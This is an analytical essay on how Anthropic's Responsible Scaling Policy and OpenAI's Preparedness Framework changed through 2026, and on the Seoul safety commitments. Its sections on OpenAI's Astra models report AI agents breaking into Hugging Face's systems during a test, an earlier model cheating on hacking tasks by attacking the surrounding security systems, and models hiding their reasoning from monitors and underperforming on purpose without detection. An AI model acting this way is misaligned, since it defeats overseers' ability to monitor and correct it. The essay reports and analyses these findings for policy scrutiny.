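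On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported trouble with another threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to publish a case showing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to determine with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. As a precaution it published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

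### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a sentence that calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
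| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements that Anthropic set for itself | Plans for Anthropic, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
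| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | One threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The recommendations for the industry describe what Anthropic thinks every developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For example, a developer whose model can greatly speed up AI research should be able to argue convincingly that not even a well-resourced state could steal or misuse the model, and that the developer's own chief executive could not bypass the rules on its use. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

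Anthropic has more modest plans for what it will do alone. It will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Its more ambitious goals are in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of projects with target dates. The policy describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic grades its own progress.

The Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. In each one, Anthropic must describe the dangers of its released models and of any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, estimate the overall risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it judges that AI across the industry poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals and list what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. In that case, the report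 also needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has blacked out so much of the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it meets the threshold for speeding up AI research. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report, publishes an opinion and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

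The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet done as well. A third promise, to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost, does not require a delay.

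The appendix has a large gap. If one rival is close behind and careless, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all its competitors are safe. Anthropic had this situation in mind when it rewrote the policy, and called it likely enough to prepare for. Its earlier promise to stop under a condition had become a promise to act if rivals do, which one careless company is enough to cancel.

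### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as the biology tests showed. The second was that governments had moved slowly and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. As an example, Anthropic cited a conclusion by RAND, a research institute, that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

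The collective action problem lay behind all three. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Pichai had made much the same point about pausing alone in the spring of 2023, and Anthropic still made its promise that September. By version 3.0, however, its expectation of help from governments had changed. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would see the danger too and help impose safeguards on everyone.

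The ambiguity of the thresholds is the weakest of the three reasons. Anthropic handled it in May 2025 by assuming the worst and adding safeguards, which it said it did at reasonable cost. The same approach would work at higher thresholds if the safeguards were affordable, so the argument depends mostly on their cost.

Karnofsky wrote that within about two years Anthropic might well cross thresholds that called for protecting its model weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think either would be a good idea. He also thought that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and that Anthropic would look alarmist.

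The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to convince themselves that a model had not crossed a threshold, if admitting that it had would mean a ruinous delay. Karnofsky argued that the company could describe the risks more honestly if an alarming conclusion did not automatically force it to stop.

### How binding the promise had been

Many critics accepted that a lone pause would have serious drawbacks but objected that Anthropic had presented the policy as a binding promise. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Others said that people had relied on the promise, such as when deciding whether to work at Anthropic. They had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the idea of stopping.

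There is good evidence that Anthropic gave this impression. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded that it had been easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the old policy as a commitment to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is hard to reconcile with the exception in version 2.0, but it shows how the company understood its promise.

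There is less evidence that people relied on the promise. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of who had made important plans because of it. The critics' claims are still plausible, since a safety researcher choosing an employer would care whether the company had promised to stop. Hubinger, whose 2023 post critics quoted to him, replied that the old text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause. He added that his argument had always depended on such policies becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

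Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first, but changed their minds as they studied it. Their main concern was that Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause clause. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action from regulators, whereas a report that admitted high risk and defended going ahead would cause less alarm. They also feared that other companies, 11 of which had adopted similar frameworks by then, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

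Williams and Freund ended up more positive after weighing three options. Anthropic could keep the clause and pause, but it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could keep the clause and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk. Or it could drop the clause openly and publish more about the dangers. They preferred the third option because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they thought it better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company would not follow.

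The argument depends heavily on that last prediction, which nobody can now test. It also leaves out a fourth option, in which Anthropic keeps the clause, with its exception, and also publishes the new reports. Karnofsky considered and rejected this option, arguing that staff need to know whether to aim for safeguards they can achieve or for ones that would make the risk very low, and that fear of triggering a pause would distort the reports. The second point is somewhat persuasive. The first is less so, because a company can have near-term targets and still keep a rule about when to stop, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 under the old policy.

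Williams and Freund proposed several measures that would burden Anthropic much less than a pause. It could promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, require the board to approve the release of models above a certain level, and support the creation of independent reviewers. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, since by Anthropic's own reasoning only regulation could solve the problem. They noted that under version 3.0 it is not even clear that Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out its own modest plans.

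The criticism continued for months. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its model Claude Mythos.

### Four more versions

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pause clause. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix on competitors does not require it. This wording describes an attitude, so no test result could show that Anthropic had violated it.

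Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of any Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model can replace the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from.

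Version 3.4, of 8 July, required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public Risk Reports. It also reduced access to the completely unredacted reports within the company. All employees with regular clearance could previously read them, but Anthropic now has to show them to only 200 employees, and the others get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said that some details had become too sensitive to share across a growing company. But employees are one of the few checks on what Anthropic hides from the public, and the change weakens that check.

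The threshold for AI research changed most. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. "Dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold. This means that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because twice the work does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

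Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared actual progress with what it would have expected without much help from AI. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much. The addition matters if other sources of progress are shrinking, because AI could then be doing half the work while the overall pace stayed the same. That could have met the threshold in April but would not in July. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and that a steady pace is not a sign of it. The reasoning is sound, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach as Anthropic was getting close to it.

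### Crossing the threshold without a pause

Anthropic reached the threshold four months later. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November 2026 it warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told them it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had shown. A document dated 9 November put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that the two judgements can both be true, because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

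METR had been investigating the same question with access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the later evidence showed that it now had.

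Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details could help other companies speed up. McCandlish promised a report on how well the company was following its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

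The announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic would be more candid once crossing a threshold no longer risked triggering a pause. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so the decision depended on Anthropic's own forecasts, and Anthropic declared the threshold met. But there are other explanations. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a known risk from investors, and METR had published its findings five days earlier.

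Under version 2.2, the equivalent threshold would have required security against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing or doing something close to it. The exception for cases where competitors were careless might have let Anthropic continue anyway. Version 3.4 instead lists projects for Anthropic to pursue, including ambitious security research, keeping records of all important AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and systematically testing whether its models have dangerous goals. If Anthropic treats its coming models as highly capable, it will also need an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report.

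Anthropic had already made progress on the list. It launched its security research projects by April 2026. In October it completed a system for finding jailbreaks automatically, almost three months ahead of its target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The system was meant to match or beat everything that outsiders had found through the company's reward programme for biological weapons safeguards, and Anthropic itself judged whether it did. This progress suggests that achievable goals can motivate a company without the threat of a pause, but it does not show that they are enough to make the next generation of models safe, as the old rule had demanded.

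Version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November, when the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August Risk Report, as Zinner noted. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that Amodei announced at the end of the month that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The policy had not required the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the same time, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the closest Anthropic still comes to its 2023 promise, but it includes no threshold, test or required safeguard. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found no explanation in Amodei's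 essay of why he was confident that Anthropic would notice if safe development became impossible, or that it would then stop.

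## OpenAI's compute pledge and its rules for dangerous models

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still had a pause clause in August 2026, when it found that a model called Astra might be good enough at hacking to trigger the clause. The clause is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy adopted in December 2023. In July 2023, OpenAI had made a simpler promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on research into controlling superintelligent AI (AI much smarter than people).

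### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. OpenAI warned that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction, and wanted to work out within four years how to control it. The company dedicated 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

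Like the pause letter of that March, the pledge supported more research on making AI safe, but OpenAI did not offer to slow down its other work. The entrepreneur Shapira objected to this later in the month of the pledge, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). How much it was depends on what "secured to date" covered, which readers disagreed about at the time. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubles its total every year. By 2027 it has 1,600 units, so a pledge of 20% of the 2023 total is 1.25% of what it owns. If OpenAI had already signed contracts for most of the computing power it would use until 2027, the pledge was much larger.

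OpenAI also did not promise all of this computing power to the new team. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received the promised computing power, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, citing TechCrunch, attributed several resignations, including Leike's, to the shortage of computing power.

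Fortune's sources were anonymous, but there were several and they agreed, so the team very probably did not get its 20%. It is harder to say whether OpenAI as a whole broke the pledge, because the company could count safety research by other teams and the four years do not end until July 2027. The promise is unmet on the public evidence, but only OpenAI's internal accounts could settle the question.

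### The first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own safety policy. OpenAI described the framework as another way of meeting its White House commitments and praised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies. The framework did not mention the pause letter, but it called pausing "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option", and its rules could halt training, one of the letter's distinctive demands. These rules were more likely modelled on Anthropic's policy than on the letter, since the policy had just shown how a company could commit to such rules.

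The framework covered four dangers: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability of a model to act on its own, for example by copying itself. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical for each danger, once without safeguards and once with them. Two rules followed from the second rating:

- OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower.
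- It could develop a model further only if every rating was high or lower, although work to make the model safer could continue.

If a model's hacking risk was critical without safeguards, OpenAI had to use safeguards to bring the risk down to high before training the model further, and to medium before releasing it. The framework gave a similar example, in which staff forecast that a model would become critical at hacking within six months, once its training finished. OpenAI would stop training the model until safeguards could hold the risk at high. An outside auditor would check the result if OpenAI could find a qualified one.

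OpenAI also promised to test its models at least every time their effective compute doubled, to have independent auditors check the ratings, and to hold yearly safety drills. A Safety Advisory Group of staff would make recommendations. The chief executive would decide, with or without the group's advice, and the board could overrule that decision.

### The 2025 revision

OpenAI rewrote the framework on 15 April 2025. The company said in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models would soon be dangerous enough to need reliable safeguards, and that it was releasing them so often that it needed faster tests. It dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical part, and kept thresholds for three areas.

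| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological weapon from start to finish without people |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
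| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown for example by months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

OpenAI could not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also had to protect the model from theft during development. A Critical model also needed safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so in all three areas the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had.

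In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the revision as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements. Press coverage focused on what was missing. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules would deal with it. OpenAI made nuclear weapons and self-copying research topics without thresholds. It also gave safety drills a lower priority and replaced the promised audits with outside testing where it saw a need and such testing was "available and feasible".

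Two less noticed changes mattered more when Astra arrived. In 2023 a model was critical at hacking if it could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model will ever do. The 2025 version required this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model could reach Critical sooner. (Inventing new kinds of attack was enough under both versions.)

The test for safeguards, however, became vaguer. The 2023 rules required safeguards to bring the risk down to a particular level on a written scale. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI's leaders decide whether the risk is small enough. The old method was to repeat the tests of dangerous ability on the model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI had a good reason for dropping it, because a model can fail to show a dangerous ability in such a test and still help an attacker who works harder to get around the safeguards.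 But outsiders can't tell from the new rule what result would count as failure.

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its own safeguards prevent less harm once criminals can get dangerous help elsewhere. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

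Anthropic had given itself a similar exception six months earlier, in version 2.0 of its policy. OpenAI's last condition is a useful limit, because two labs with this provision cannot keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer can still set the minimum, and OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

Within months, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, High for biological weapons, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By December the company was preparing for every new model to reach High at hacking, because its models' score on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High at hacking.

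On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, was Critical. OpenAI was already tightening its security after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards.

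OpenAI then introduced stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, less network access, encryption of the model's weights, and automated monitoring of its reasoning that could alert staff to interrupt it. The company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the rest continue.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that many of its research jobs were still paused. It was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It estimated that safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The 2023 pledge also used a figure of 20%, but for the share of the company's computing power to be set aside for research.

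OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical for hacking, the first such rating for any OpenAI model, and stated that its safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

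OpenAI based the rating partly on trials in which its experts gave Astra a goal and let it work without advice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved far more of its challenges than the previous model did, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used Irregular's finding to argue that Astra was only High, and it deserves credit for choosing the rating with more burdensome consequences.

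### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

If a model is Critical at hacking, the framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified "safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI's announcement of the rating links to the April 2025 revision, so this was the rule in force. The table compares this rule and three related provisions with what the company did.

| The 2025 framework | OpenAI's actions in 2026 |
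|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level | Paused the Astra work that did not meet its new controls, and continued the rest |
| Have adequate safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring, and required tests of the model's behaviour before staff could use it |
| Publish test results, the reasons for release and the safeguards | Published them in the system card on the day of release |
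| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Promised an update on 18 August, then rated Astra under the existing text |

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on making Astra more capable until it had a complete standard, but it did not. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the previous weeks, so some development continued while it was still working them out.

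OpenAI has a reasonable defence. In August it had not concluded that Astra was Critical, and by the time it did, the new controls existed. It may regard those controls as the standard the framework called for, which the framework does not require to be public. But this makes the rule very hard for outsiders to check, because the framework lists security controls only for High models. OpenAI's defence would have been weaker under the 2023 version, when a forecast of critical risk was enough to stop training.

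OpenAI therefore partly kept the rule. It stopped some of its most important training and said the new security work had caused great cost and delay. However, it never fully halted Astra's development, and the Hugging Face break-in, not the framework, caused part of the stoppage.

It is also uncertain whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

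The system card's results on monitoring are more worrying. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning revealed. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the monitors usually failed to notice. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether the model could do so.

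OpenAI pointed out that most of this evidence came from tests in which people had told the model to evade the monitors. But in one test, Astra revealed less in its reasoning after testers merely mentioned that a monitor was reading it. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack in that test. OpenAI could not be confident of catching Astra if it behaved badly, so the case for releasing it depends heavily on how well it behaved in tests.

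### The British test

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and rated it Critical at hacking too. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute said its own results supported the rating for both models. The institute had asked the models to break into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

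A setup error had given the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The simulated company also had no security staff watching for attacks, and the institute tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The institute nevertheless thought its results were more likely to understate the models' abilities than overstate them. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and that users need separate approval for its hacking functions, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

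The British test is good evidence that OpenAI was right to call the models Critical. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, because they were turned off for the test. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the measures for GPT-6.2 Astra "are not nothing" but probably would not be enough if it mattered most. OpenAI reported that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model was worse at resisting jailbreaks, and adjusted it to refuse more high-risk requests.

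### The case for changing the rules, and against

OpenAI is rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no finished version seems to have appeared by early December. In May, the company published a companion document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. The document also covers harmful manipulation, a subject close to the one OpenAI had dropped from the framework a year earlier.

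OpenAI's best argument for a framework that can change is that nobody knew in 2023 what the dangers would look like. The company admitted at the time that its thresholds were speculative. Most of its rules apply when it is about to release a model, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so following the 2025 text exactly might not have prevented it.

Some of the company's newer practices go further than that text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live access to the internet. It has also paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

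Critics had complained that Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and the same complaint applies to OpenAI's framework. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearly better than the first, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The blogger also described the Critical threshold for hacking as "extremely high", though Astra crossed it less than 17 months later.

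Both sides have a point. OpenAI needed to add rules about training and testing, and waiting would have been foolish. But the rule about halting is useful only if it still applies when stopping is expensive. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing its standard for Critical models and promising that any weaker rule would apply only to models it had not yet begun to train.

AI self-improvement may be the next test of OpenAI's rules. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that rates High in this area. At that level, the 2025 framework requires only stronger security. The halt applies at the Critical level, one sign of which is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is only a doubling of the pace.

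## The Seoul safety commitments of 2024

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote rules on when to stop work on a dangerous model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to have such rules. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as companies in China and the Gulf.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

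In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The request covered nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October.

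The UK Government issued its own suggestions the same day. It wanted each company to decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and at what level of danger it would "slow or, in fact, pause" its work until it had better safeguards. Its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes these suggestions as points of reference that companies did not have to follow.

The word "pause" entered official advice seven months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, but the idea came more directly from the companies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy five weeks before the advice, and the government noted that several companies were already putting the approach into practice. The government adopted the conditional pause that supporters of such policies preferred, rather than the immediate one in the letter.

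The countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed on a declaration that encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. Four developers also agreed to allow testing of their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

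### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen companies had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and two organisations from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States.

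The companies reaffirmed all eight subjects of the White House commitments, from red-teaming to research on social harms. They then added eight points on severe risks, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full. The central promises work as a sequence:

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it was reduced. It explains how it chose them and gives examples, with advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate.
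2. It assesses each model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close the model is to a threshold.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, and how it will put them in place.
4. It continues to develop or release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. If no safeguards can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

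Each company had to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. The other points concern staffing, research into better safeguards, and openness. A company may keep details secret if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal more commercial information than the public benefit justifies. It should still share those details with its home government or another trusted body.

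### How close the last promise comes to a pause

*Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) reported the promise not to develop a model as one of the summit's big outcomes. The term "kill switch" is misleading because nobody outside a company gained the power to switch anything off. Sloan pointed out that the agreement had no legal force, did not define the thresholds, and did not cover rivals that had not signed.

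The Seoul promise partly meets one of the pause letter's two distinctive demands, because it covers training as well as release, but it does not require all the labs to stop together, which was the other. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, so one could stop while the rest carried on. Even that company could keep training other models whose risks it considered tolerable.

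The Seoul promise is stricter than the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI in one respect, because it makes no exception based on what competitors do. A company that cannot make its model safe must stop even if a careless rival is about to release an equally dangerous one.

The companies reserved the right to change their approach to any of the eight points, as long as they published their reasons. The promise to stop is part of the fourth point, so a company could argue that it may change that promise too. Anthropic published a long explanation when it removed its pause clause in February 2026. On a narrower reading, companies may change their methods but not the promise itself, so Anthropic no longer fully meets the commitments. The wording allows both readings, and nobody has the authority to decide which is correct.

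A company also reaches this last resort only if it concludes that its safeguards cannot work. OpenAI, for example, judged its safeguards for Astra good enough, so by its own assessment it had no need to stop.

Yoshua Bengio, who had advised on the pause letter, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor.

### Who published a framework

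Eight companies had frameworks in time for the Paris summit. METR named them in a list dated 8 February 2025, two days before the summit opened: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's framework was still a draft, which the company finished in August.

By December 2025 Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia had also published frameworks, and some of them may have met the deadline too. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM and Samsung as partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

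Ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had clearly kept the simplest promise, to publish a safety framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two major Chinese developers, never signed. A framework is most useful if it is in place before the danger arises, and Magic published its policy before it had trained a model that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. Other companies behind the leaders might argue that the commitments apply only to such models.

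### When five companies would stop

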